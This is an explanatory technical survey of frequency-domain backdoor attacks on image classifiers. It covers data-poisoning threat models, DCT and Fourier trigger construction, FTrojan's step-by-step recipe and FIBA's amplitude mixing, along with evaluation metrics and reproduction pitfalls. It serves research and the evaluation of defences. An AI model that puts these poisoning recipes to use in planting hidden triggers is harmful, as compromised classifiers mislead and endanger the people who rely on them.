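# Frequency-domain backdoors in convolutional networks and how far their triggers generalise

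## Backdoors, image frequencies and the measurements needed

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an output an attacker chose in advance when the input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a sticker in one corner of a photograph. In a frequency-domain backdoor, the designer treats the image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes of brightness to fine detail, and alters the strength of some of them. When the image is converted back into pixels, the alteration usually spreads thinly over the whole picture, where people may not notice it. The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across an image and combine the responses, layer by layer, to decide what the image shows.

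### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard first example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used an ordinary CNN that read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, after checking that this corner is always dark in the originals. They then gave each copy a false label (a 1 became a 5, for example), added the copies to the training data and retrained the network.

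Training reduces the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels, with no explicit signal that the pixel matters. But a 1 labelled "5" looks like any other 1 except for the pixel, so the easiest way to fit all the poisoned copies at once is to make the output depend on it. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of true and false digit. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label. In a related attack that shifted every digit's label up by one, they found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

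A user who checks such a network on held-out images sees nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger. The same paper also reports testing a poisoned traffic-sign detector on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker's power varies a good deal across such experiments. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. It also notes that a backdoor attacker must be able to alter test data as well as training data, because the trigger has to be added to the image that the model is meant to get wrong.

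In the usual threat model for frequency-domain backdoors, the attacker can tamper only with the training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a strict version, in which the attacker adds a few examples to the training set and knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the data. Around 50 poisoned images, against some 600,000 clean ones, were enough to make a face-recognition network accept the trigger more than 90% of the time. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same model. Its attacker may alter some training data but cannot see or change the loss function, the training schedule or the network's structure, and after training can only submit images.

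BadNets itself is an exception, because its attacker trains the network and hands it over. Gu and colleagues sometimes changed the step size or batch size to make training converge. Early papers also disagreed about which threat model was standard. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, give the attacker total control of training and call that the standard threat model. An evaluator comparing attacks should note which assumption each result needs, since only an attacker who controls the training, and not just the data, can tune the network to the trigger.

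Five attacks that work in pixel space recur as comparisons:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the carrier image (the ordinary image to which a trigger is added).
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a fixed picture $k$, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the carrier $x$ at a low weight $\alpha$, giving $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha k$.
- IAD, the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, trains a generator network alongside the classifier, so that each image gets its own trigger and the trigger made for one image fails on another.
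- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the carrier very slightly with a smooth, fixed warp, and trains the network to ignore other warps.
- ISSBA, the attack of Li and colleagues, uses a network built for hiding messages in pictures to write a short text string into each image as faint noise, which therefore differs from image to image.

Blend and ISSBA, as originally defined, are data-only attacks. IAD, WaNet and BadNets assume control of training, but the BadNets patch also works well through data alone, and Li and colleagues ran it that way as a baseline.

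### Images as sums of waves

Most of the attacks and detectors discussed here use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a reversible transform that writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For an image with $M\times N$ pixels, where $x(m,n)$ is the brightness at row $m$ and column $n$, the two-dimensional DCT is

$$X(u,v)=w_M(u)\,w_N(v)\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{M}\left(m+\tfrac12\right)u\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)v\right]$$

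with weights $w_N(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w_N(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for $k>0$, and likewise for $M$. Each coefficient $X(u,v)$ measures how much of one cosine pattern the image contains. The indices $u$ and $v$ count how fast the pattern oscillates down and across the image, so $(0,0)$, at the top left of the usual plot, is the lowest frequency and the bottom right corner is the highest. (The text of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the source of the FTrojan attack, gives the direction backwards, though its band numbers follow the usual order.) A colour image has three channels, and the transform applies to each separately.

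For a flat row of four pixels, (10, 10, 10, 10), the zero-frequency coefficient is $\sqrt{1/4}\times 40=20$. At every other frequency the positive and negative parts of the cosine cancel, so the transform is (20, 0, 0, 0). The row that alternates as fast as four pixels allow, (10, −10, 10, −10), has a transform of about (0, 7.65, 0, 18.48). Most of it is at the highest frequency, but some is at a lower one. This is because the fastest cosine, sampled at four points, is larger in magnitude in the middle than at the ends, so it does not exactly match a row whose values all have equal magnitude.

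Those weights make the transform orthonormal, so it conserves energy, meaning that the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixels. For the flat row, the pixels give $4\times10^2=400$ and the coefficients give $20^2=400$. For the alternating row, $7.65^2+18.48^2$ is also 400, up to rounding. Not all software uses these weights by default. SciPy's unnormalised DCT returns 80 for the flat row instead of 20, so a trigger strength reported as "a coefficient change of 30" can't be interpreted without knowing the scaling.

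The DCT is also linear, so adding a fixed pattern to any image adds that pattern's spectrum to the image's spectrum. A designer can therefore write a trigger directly as a list of coefficient changes. This holds exactly only until the software rounds the result to whole brightness levels and clips it to the range 0 to 255. It also applies only to triggers that are added to the image. A patch that replaces pixels, or a warp that moves them, changes each carrier image by a different amount.

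Linearity and energy conservation together explain the appeal of frequency triggers, since a large change to one coefficient can make only a small change to each pixel. Raising one coefficient of a 32×32 greyscale image by 32 produces a total squared change of $32^2=1024$ over 1,024 pixels, so the mean squared change is exactly 1. If both of the coefficient's indices are above zero, no pixel moves by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255. The same energy spent on a single pixel would shift it by 32 levels.

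Some attacks use the Fourier transform instead, which replaces the cosines with complex waves:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(um/M+vn/N\right)}=A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

Here $A=|F|$ is the amplitude, or strength, of a wave, and $\varphi$, the angle of the complex number $F$, is its phase, which fixes where the crests lie. The alternating row gives (0, 0, 40, 0), a single wave with amplitude 40 and phase 0. Sliding the row by one pixel, to (−10, 10, −10, 10), changes the coefficient to −40, so the amplitude is still 40 but the phase has moved by half a turn. Sliding a whole image, with wraparound at the edges, likewise changes phases but leaves every amplitude the same. Phase therefore carries much of the layout of a picture. One can alter amplitudes quite a lot and still recognise the objects.

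Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks’ Triggers*, averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and found that the contribution shrank steadily from low to high frequencies. This agrees with older studies of natural images, in which the average spectrum falls off roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ near 2. If the spectrum is read as energy, doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter as much. Low frequencies dominate because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, since surfaces and skies change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture.

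For example, the gently brightening row (100, 102, 104, 106) has a transform of about (206, −4.46, 0, −0.32), with more than 99.9% of the energy in the first coefficient. If a trigger adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to that row, a change of one brightness level per pixel, then by linearity the last coefficient changes by 1.85, nearly six times its original magnitude, while the first is unchanged. A trigger too faint to see can therefore stand out in the spectrum if it sits at frequencies where photographs have little energy. Zeng and colleagues found such high-frequency traces in all the earlier triggers they examined, including BadNets and Blend, and later spectral detectors are based on this finding. Patches leave traces because they have sharp edges, and blends do so because overlaying two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

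### Scoring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Papers differ slightly in how they count it. Li and colleagues replace clean images with poisoned versions and divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the training set. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to an intact set, so copies amounting to 10% of the original data make up about 9.1% of the enlarged training set.

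Benign accuracy (BA) is the backdoored model's accuracy on images without a trigger. Measuring how much the backdoor lowers this accuracy requires comparing BA with the accuracy of a clean model trained in the same way.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The test images should come from the other classes. In a balanced ten-class problem, including the target class would give a trigger that does nothing an ASR of about 10%, since an accurate model puts those images in the target class anyway. One useful control is to apply the trigger to a clean model, which gave Li and colleagues an ASR of 0.0% on objects and 0.1% on faces. Another, used by Chen and colleagues, is to test the backdoored model with a wrong trigger, which should fail.

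Two further numbers describe how much the trigger changes the picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) comes from the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and the triggered image, and its unit is the decibel:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Higher means closer. The single-coefficient change above, with an MSE of 1, scores 48.1 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows and averages the results:

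$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\mu_x\mu_y}{c_1+\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\sigma_{xy}}{c_2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

In each window, $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Their clean model reached a BA of 94.7%, which gives a sense of typical values.

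| Attack | BA (%) | ASR (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.5 | 100 | 25.8 | 0.956 |
| Blend | 94.3 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 0.784 |
| WaNet | 93.4 | 98.5 | 31.5 | 0.978 |

PSNR and SSIM are poor measures of visibility. The BadNets patch is easy to spot but scores better than Blend on both, because it leaves most of the image untouched. PSNR does not distinguish energy spread over the whole picture from energy packed into one corner. The scores also depend heavily on an attack's settings, which can differ between attacks with the same name. Li and colleagues report 45.8 dB for Blend on ImageNet photographs, against 21.0 dB in the table, but their Blend trigger was a faint 20×20 square in a 224×224 image. It had the best PSNR of the attacks they compared, and they still judged it quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

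### Four meanings of "the trigger generalises"

Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) conclude in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* that CNNs generalise to poisoned images by memorising how the trigger's changes are distributed over frequencies. If so, we need to know how much this memory covers, but "generalise" can refer to at least four results here, and each needs its own experiment.

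The most modest claim about generalisation is that the trigger works on new carrier images. The attack success rate (ASR) on held-out test data measures this. A harder test uses carriers from a different source. Li and colleagues trained ISSBA-backdoored classifiers on ImageNet objects and on celebrity faces, then added triggers to 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and to 1,000 images of random pixels. ASR was at least 99.9% in every case. The random-pixel result needs a control because a classifier has to assign noise to some class, so an evaluator should check which class it chooses without a trigger.

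A trigger may also work in altered form, when the version used at test time differs from the version used in training. That difference is a trigger shift, and one can score its cost as the trigger generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}=\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{training trigger}}-\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_{\text{unseen triggers}}\right)$$

where the bar means an average over the triggers not seen in training. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving each image the noise pattern made for a different image. On ImageNet, ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, a gap of 76.2 points. On faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, perhaps, they suggest, because faces resemble one another. So the same attack that carried over almost perfectly to foreign carriers could be very particular about its trigger, and how particular depended on the data. The gap stops at zero because some shifts help the attacker.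 Chen and colleagues found that ASR rises with the blending weight used at test time, so an attacker can poison with a faint pattern and strike with a strong one.

Whether a trigger survives image processing is a separate question. Compression, blurring, resizing and cameras alter the carrier and trigger together, and are usually chosen without regard to the trigger. The two questions overlap for a linear filter, because filtering the sum of a carrier and a trigger gives the filtered carrier plus the filtered trigger. JPEG compression rounds coefficients, so its effects on the carrier and trigger can't be separated as cleanly. Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet by photographing images displayed on a screen and feeding the photographs to the classifier, and they report that ASR stayed near 100%.

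In all three of these cases, the evaluator holds one trained network fixed and varies its inputs. In the remaining use of the word, the researcher repeats the attack on another architecture or another kind of data, poisoning a new training set and training a new network, and reports that it works there too. Li and colleagues did this with VGG-16, an older CNN design, and got an ASR of 98.6% on ImageNet. This shows that the attack method carries over, but it does not measure how far any one trained backdoor generalises, because the second network learned its own backdoor from its own poisoned data.

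The two are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the same words for both. Li and colleagues use the heading "out-of-dataset generalization" for the COCO test, and almost the same heading for an experiment in which they reused a trigger generator from one dataset to poison another and then trained a new classifier. The BadNets work on traffic signs includes a case between the two. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish ones. Part of the original backdoor survived in the layers they did not retrain. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started out clean.

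It is just as easy to misread an attack's failure to repeat on another architecture. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with WaNet and trained three architectures. The attack success rate was 98.5% on ResNet-18 and 99.4% on VGG-16, but 22.1% on ViT-Small, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. BadNets reached 100% on all three. The low WaNet figure means that this recipe, with these settings, mostly failed to plant a backdoor in the transformer, and it is not evidence that the ResNet's backdoor responds to a narrower range of triggers.

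## Adding a fixed frequency pattern to an image

The simplest frequency-domain backdoor adds the same few numbers to the spectrum of every poisoned image. FTrojan, which Wang and colleagues presented at ECCV 2022, is the standard example and a common baseline in later papers. It assumes the usual data-only attacker, who designs a trigger, adds it to 5% of the training images and relabels those images as the target class.

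### The construction

For a colour image, the recipe has five steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue (RGB) to YUV, where Y holds brightness and U and V hold colour differences. People notice small changes of colour less than small changes of brightness, so the trigger goes into U and V. A change there also reaches all three RGB channels on the way back, which should make it easier for the network to pick up.
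2. Divide U and V into blocks of 32×32 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image is a single block, while a 224×224 photograph has 49. Larger blocks take longer to compute, and smaller ones distort the picture more at the same trigger strength.
3. Apply the DCT to each block. Wang and colleagues preferred it to the Fourier transform because it concentrates an image's energy in fewer coefficients.
4. Add a fixed amount to the coefficients at (15,15) and (31,31). The amount is 30 for small images and 50 for 224×224 ones.
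5. Invert the DCT and convert back to RGB.

The two positions in step 4 balance invisibility against resistance to smoothing. Changes at (31,31), the highest frequency in the block, are hard to see, but smoothing filters remove them easily. Changes at lower frequencies survive smoothing better but become visible if the trigger is strong, so the designers put one change at the highest frequency and one in the middle of the range. This gives limited protection against compression. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), FTrojan's attack success rate after compression averaged 24.8% over three datasets.

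Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a frequency band "with a fixed magnitude", which could mean setting each coefficient to 30 rather than adding 30 to it. Only adding fits the rest of the paper, because it makes the same change to every image. The two methods give almost the same result on smooth photographs, whose colour channels have coefficients close to zero at these frequencies, but they differ on detailed images.

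### How far each pixel moves

With the orthonormal weights defined earlier, the cosine pattern for one coefficient of a 32×32 block has a height of at most $\sqrt{2/32}\times\sqrt{2/32}=2/32$, provided both indices are above zero. Adding 30 to that coefficient therefore changes a pixel by at most $30\times 2/32=1.875$ levels, and two coefficients change it by at most 3.75. Written out, the change to U at row $m$ and column $n$, and equally to V, is

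$$p(m,n)=1.875\left[\cos\tfrac{15\pi(m+\frac12)}{32}\cos\tfrac{15\pi(n+\frac12)}{32}+\cos\tfrac{31\pi(m+\frac12)}{32}\cos\tfrac{31\pi(n+\frac12)}{32}\right]$$

The first term repeats about every 4.3 pixels in each direction. The second is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide that fades from the middle of the block towards its edges. The two never peak at the same pixel, so the largest combined change is about 3.2 levels.

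Because the transform conserves energy, the coefficient changes alone determine the mean squared change per pixel. Raising two coefficients by 30 in each of U and V produces a total squared change of $2\times30^2=1800$ per channel, or about 1.76 per pixel over 1,024 pixels.

Turning this into an RGB figure requires a conversion convention, because several colour spaces go by the name YUV. The one used in most JPEG files, full-range BT.601 YCbCr, converts back as follows, with U and V measured from their neutral value:

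$$R=Y+1.402V,\qquad G=Y-0.344U-0.714V,\qquad B=Y+1.772U$$

Adding $p$ to both U and V changes red by $1.402p$, green by $-1.058p$ and blue by $1.772p$, so the trigger is a very faint texture of magenta and green. The mean of the three squared factors is 2.075, and the mean of $p^2$ is about 1.76. The mean squared error is therefore about $2.075\times1.76=3.65$, which gives a PSNR of about 42.5 dB.

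*Supplementary Material for An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 40.9 dB for CIFAR-10. Repeating the calculation for its other settings helps locate the difference.

| Channels changed | Block size | Amount added | Calculated PSNR (dB) | Reported PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, G and B | 32×32 | 30 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
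| U and V | 32×32 | 30 | 42.5 | 40.9 |
| U and V | 16×16 | 30 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| U and V | 8×8 | 30 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| U and V (ImageNet) | 32×32 | 50 | 38.1 | 37.7 |

The RGB trigger, which needs no colour conversion, matches exactly. The U and V triggers all fall short, but by less as they get stronger. A small, roughly constant error would cause this, probably from rounding or truncation to whole levels during the colour conversion.

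The match also indicates that the experiments used the orthonormal DCT, which has weights of $\sqrt{2/N}$, although the formula in the supplement has $2/\sqrt N$. With the printed weights and their exact inverse, the same 30 would move each pixel half as far and the RGB trigger would score 51.7 dB.

The printed colour formulas are also wrong. They resemble those for YIQ, an older television colour space, but with some signs reversed. A grey pixel of (100, 100, 100) comes back from them as roughly (62, 140, 206). Anyone reproducing the attack should use a library's conversion and record which one.

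### The same trigger as a fixed pattern of pixels

Wang and colleagues remark that their trigger, once defined in the frequency domain, corresponds to fixed pixel values, and that one can add those values directly without repeating the transforms. This follows from linearity. If $D$ is the DCT and $\delta$ is the list of coefficient changes, then

$$D^{-1}\big(D(x)+\delta\big)=x+D^{-1}(\delta)$$

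The second term does not depend on the image $x$. The colour conversion is also linear, so apart from rounding and clipping, the method adds the same small picture to every image. The attacker could compute that picture once, or draw it by hand, and then add it without using a DCT. FTrojan closely resembles Blend in this respect, although it doesn't dim the carrier image to make room for the pattern.

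A high ASR does not show that the network represents frequencies in any general sense. The pattern is designed in the frequency domain, but the network still receives pixels and can learn the trigger from them directly. For example, a 2×2 filter with weights of +1 and −1 in a checkerboard gives zero wherever brightness is flat or slopes evenly. Near the centre of a triggered block, the trigger's checkerboard has an amplitude of about 3.3 levels in the blue channel, so the same filter gives about 13. Experiments on altered triggers are needed to determine whether a trained network does something like this or something that would also respond to other patterns with a similar spectrum.

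The pattern's position is also fixed, and mirroring a block from left to right turns $p$ into $-p$ because 15 and 31 are both odd. Random mirroring is a common augmentation for CIFAR-10. If it is applied after poisoning, the network trains on both versions of the trigger.

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint, suggests that an attacker could use the trigger in the physical world by sticking a nearly transparent film over an object. That seems optimistic for this pattern, because the squares of the checkerboard are one pixel wide and the camera would have to sample the film at exactly the right scale and alignment.

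*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of reimplemented attacks and defences, lists FTrojan's trigger as the same for every image but "non-additive". FTrojan's authors describe the trigger as additive, so an evaluator who groups attacks by that property should put FTrojan with the additive ones.

### How well the attack works

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB), CIFAR-10, a 16-class subset of ImageNet, and photographs of 60 public figures (PubFig). They trained small CNNs on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN, on the ImageNet subset and PubFig. The table gives results for the default attack, which changes both coefficients in U and V, and the ASR of four variants, all as percentages.

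| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | BA | ASR | ASR, (15,15) only | ASR, (31,31) only | ASR, trigger in Y, U and V | ASR, trigger in R, G and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 | 99.36 | 99.94 | 99.22 | 99.81 | – | – |
| GTSRB | 97.20 | 96.63 | 99.25 | 98.59 | 99.12 | 98.35 | 92.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12 | 86.05 | 99.97 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 99.96 | 95.99 |
| ImageNet | 79.60 | 78.63 | 99.38 | 99.75 | 99.14 | 99.38 | 95.46 |
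| PubFig | 89.50 | 88.62 | 99.83 | 97.86 | 99.93 | 99.93 | 99.25 |

MNIST images are greyscale, so the attack adds the trigger directly to their only channel. The default attack has an average ASR of 99.67% and an average accuracy loss of 0.71 points. The paper gives 98.78% and 0.56 points for it, but those are the averages over every variant in the table.

Either coefficient alone is enough for a high ASR on unfiltered images, so the case for using both is that they help the trigger survive filters. The RGB version is the weakest on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the second weakest on PubFig, after the version that uses only (15,15). Wang and colleagues suggest that frequencies are "more messy" in RGB channels and say that this version also looks worse, though its PSNR on CIFAR-10 is nearly 5 dB better than the default's.

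There are simpler explanations. Adding the same pattern to red, green and blue changes only brightness, and the pattern has less than half the pixel energy of the default trigger. Fine brightness detail in photographs can also obscure it, whereas photographs usually have much less fine detail in colour. PSNR counts brightness and colour errors alike, so it doesn't measure the advantage that led the designers to choose U and V.

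The comparison with other attacks is less informative. FTrojan had a higher ASR than every other attack in the paper, including a BadNets patch at 94.8% on CIFAR-10. But Tajalli and colleagues got 100% from BadNets at the same poisoning rate, so the patch in the FTrojan paper was probably not as effective as it could have been.

The CIFAR-10 network was also weak by current standards, with a clean accuracy of 87%. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, used an 18-layer residual network that reached 93.1% when clean. With FTrojan it kept 92.5% accuracy and had an ASR of 99.8%. They also report ASRs of 99.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 99.2% on a face-attribute task. Their figures for MNIST and GTSRB match the original ones to two decimal places, even though they describe a different network for GTSRB. They probably copied these numbers,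 which shouldn't count as a replication. *DCInject* (2026) gives another CIFAR-10 result, an ASR of 99.88%.

The attack needs few poisoned images. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 10% and found that ASR was high on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10 at rates of 1% and above. On CIFAR-10 it was already high at 0.1%, or 50 images. Benign accuracy hardly changed. They also varied the amount added to each coefficient from 1 to 50, and ASR became high above a threshold that depended on the dataset. They saw no obvious visual flaws in the images when the amount added was 100 or less.

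On large images, the trigger does not have to cover the whole picture. With 4 of the 49 blocks poisoned, ASR was only 15.5% on ImageNet and 9.6% on PubFig, but with 9 blocks it was 90.6% and 99.9%. BA differs between block counts, which suggests that the authors trained a new network for each one. If so, the experiment shows how many blocks the trigger needs to plant a backdoor, but not that a network trained with all 49 blocks poisoned would respond to a trigger in only 9.

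In the harder clean-label setting, the attacker leaves the labels alone and poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so an inspector finds no wrong labels. The ordinary content of these images already predicts the label, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. To counter this, Wang and colleagues first distorted each poisoned image with an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the image hard to classify, and raised the trigger strength to 50. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 97.7% with both coefficients, 94.9% with (31,31) alone and 53.3% with (15,15) alone, so the choice of coefficient mattered far more than it did with false labels.

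Wang and colleagues also report that the attack got past the defences they tried, but *Dont FREAK Out* (2023) later presented a spectral detector that caught 99.8% of FTrojan's images with 4.3% false alarms.

### Faults in reproduction

Most mistakes in reproducing FTrojan leave the program running and produce plausible numbers. Two checks catch many of them before training starts.

The first check is to apply the trigger to a uniform mid-grey 32×32 image, keep the result in floating point and subtract the original. With the colour convention above, the red, green and blue changes should be in the ratio 1.40 : −1.06 : 1.77 at every pixel, and the largest blue change should be about 5.7 levels. The second check is to run real images through the same code with the trigger strength set to zero. The output should match the input, and a backdoored network should classify it normally.

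The common faults are these:

- **DCT scaling.** SciPy's unnormalised DCT makes these coefficients 64 times larger than the orthonormal ones for a 32×32 block. Adding 30 then moves a pixel by at most 0.03 levels per coefficient, and saving the image removes the trigger completely. The PSNR of the saved file is infinite, and ASR stays at the level of a model without a backdoor.
- **Rounding.** Whole brightness levels do little harm to a trigger of strength 30. At strength 2, however, no colour changes by as much as 0.4 levels, so an 8-bit file is identical to the original. Part of any apparent threshold in trigger strength may therefore come from the file format and not from the network. A telltale sign is an ASR that differs between images held in memory and the same images reloaded from disk. Truncating instead of rounding has another effect: it darkens the poisoned images slightly, and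 the network could learn that as an accidental trigger. The zero-strength check exposes this.
- **Clipping and wraparound.** A black pixel can't get darker or a white one lighter, so on MNIST's black background the negative half of the pattern disappears. The difference image then contains only brightened pixels. If the code doesn't clip at all, 8-bit arithmetic can turn 257 into 1 and scatter bright or dark specks over the picture. Wang and colleagues may have met this themselves. Their trigger in all three YUV channels scores 25.7 dB on GTSRB, but even if every pixel moved by the largest amount the pattern allows, the score should be about 31 dB.
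- **Channel order.** The image library OpenCV loads colours as blue, green, red. If the same mistake affects training and testing, red and blue merely exchange their parts of the trigger, and neither PSNR nor ASR need change, so only the grey-image check reveals it. If it affects testing alone, BA falls because every carrier has the wrong colours. ASR may hold up, since the red and blue changes have the same sign and similar size. Skipping the colour conversion and writing the trigger into green and blue is easier to spot, because PSNR rises to about 47.4 dB.
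- **Trigger added before resizing.** Wang and colleagues resize first and then add the trigger. In the opposite order, halving the image by averaging groups of four pixels leaves 55% of the (15,15) pattern's height and almost none of the (31,31) checkerboard. If this happens only at test time, BA looks normal while ASR drops. The evaluator should compute the difference image from the arrays that actually enter the network.
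- **Target-class images counted in ASR.** In the preprint, Wang and colleagues count images "incorrectly and successfully classified" as the target, which excludes those that belonged there already. Including them in a balanced ten-class test turns a true ASR of 50% into about 55%. Wu and colleagues' robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their original class, helps to find the error. An image can't count towards both measures when the target class is absent, so a sum above 100% means that someone has left it in.

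## Building a trigger from another image's spectrum

FTrojan's trigger is a short list of coefficient changes that its designers chose by hand. Other attacks transfer part of the spectrum of a second picture, the trigger image, to the carrier. In most of them, the pattern they add varies from carrier to carrier, so it is less obvious what the poisoned images have in common for a network to learn.

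### Mixing amplitudes and keeping phase

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, proposed an attack on medical image classifiers that borrows only amplitude. It has four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the carrier $x$ and the trigger image $t$, and split each result into amplitude and phase.
2. In a square of low frequencies, replace the carrier's amplitude with a weighted average of the two amplitudes.
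3. Keep the carrier's phase everywhere, and its amplitude outside the square.
4. Recombine amplitude and phase and invert the transform.

In symbols, with $u$ and $v$ counted in both directions from zero frequency,

$$A'(u,v)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)A_x(u,v)+\alpha A_t(u,v) & \text{if } |u|\le\beta M \text{ and } |v|\le\beta N\\ A_x(u,v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$x'=F^{-1}\!\left(A'\,e^{i\varphi_x}\right)$$

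For skin photographs, Feng and colleagues set $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$, so the square covers about 4% of the coefficients. Most software puts zero frequency in the corner of the array, so the code must shift it to the centre before applying a central mask. Without that shift, the attack mixes the highest frequencies instead of the lowest.

A row of four pixels shows the effect of keeping the carrier's phase. The carrier is (100, 102, 104, 106), which brightens steadily, and the trigger is (200, 160, 120, 160), which dips at the third pixel. Mixing the trigger's amplitudes into the carrier's at $\alpha=0.15$, for every frequency except the highest, gives about (104.6, 106.6, 116.5, 118.5). This row is brighter and has more contrast than the carrier, but it still rises from left to right. Blend at the same weight gives (115, 110.7, 106.4, 114.1), which has the trigger's dip.

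In a photograph, too, an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. Changing amplitudes makes the edge stronger or weaker without moving it. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) note that an image rebuilt from phase alone often keeps the general appearance of the original, while one rebuilt from amplitude alone is a small bright region on a dark background. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, extend the point to speech and crystal structures. However, amplitude can dominate in textures whose energy is concentrated at a few frequencies, according to ImagePhaseCongruency's software demonstration *Amplitude swapping*.

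The trigger can still be visible when phase is kept. The square includes zero frequency, so the average brightness of each colour channel moves 15% of the way towards the trigger image's. If the two averages differ by 60 levels, the whole channel shifts by 9 levels, which alone lowers the PSNR to 29 dB. On CT scans, Feng and colleagues saw abnormal shading once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.2.

They tested the attack on ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs in eight classes, using ResNet50 and poisoning 10% of the data. ASR was 99.5%, and BA was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for a clean model. BadNets, Blend and WaNet also had ASRs above 99%, so amplitude mixing has no advantage in success rate here. Three other trigger images gave ASRs between 99.2% and 99.7%.

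Segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, is a better test of the case for keeping phase, because an attack that moves pixels misaligns them with their labels. On kidney scans, the attacks aimed to make the model label tumour pixels as healthy organ. WaNet succeeded on 21.7% of them and FIBA on 71.4%. But Blend reached 67.6%, and the 3.8-point gap between it and FIBA is smaller than their standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points.

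### What an amplitude trigger teaches the network

Inside the square, the change to each Fourier coefficient is

$$\alpha\,(A_t-A_x)\,e^{i\varphi_x}$$

The carrier's phase appears in this expression, so the added waves have their crests in different places in different carriers. A filter that matches one fixed pixel pattern would not find the added waves. The attack pulls every carrier towards the same set of amplitudes, $A_t$. *AS-FIBA* (2024), which adapts the attack to face restoration, confirms that the change is mostly at low frequencies, where its mean squared size was 312.2, compared with 0.55 at high frequencies.

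CNNs can learn from amplitude. An example in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) combined the phase of a revolver image with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle image. People could still recognise the revolver, but a CNN classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle. This example replaced the whole amplitude spectrum, so it makes FIBA's result plausible but doesn't explain it. A simpler explanation may be that the network responds to the shift in average colour. An evaluator could test this by restoring each poisoned image's original channel averages and measuring ASR again.

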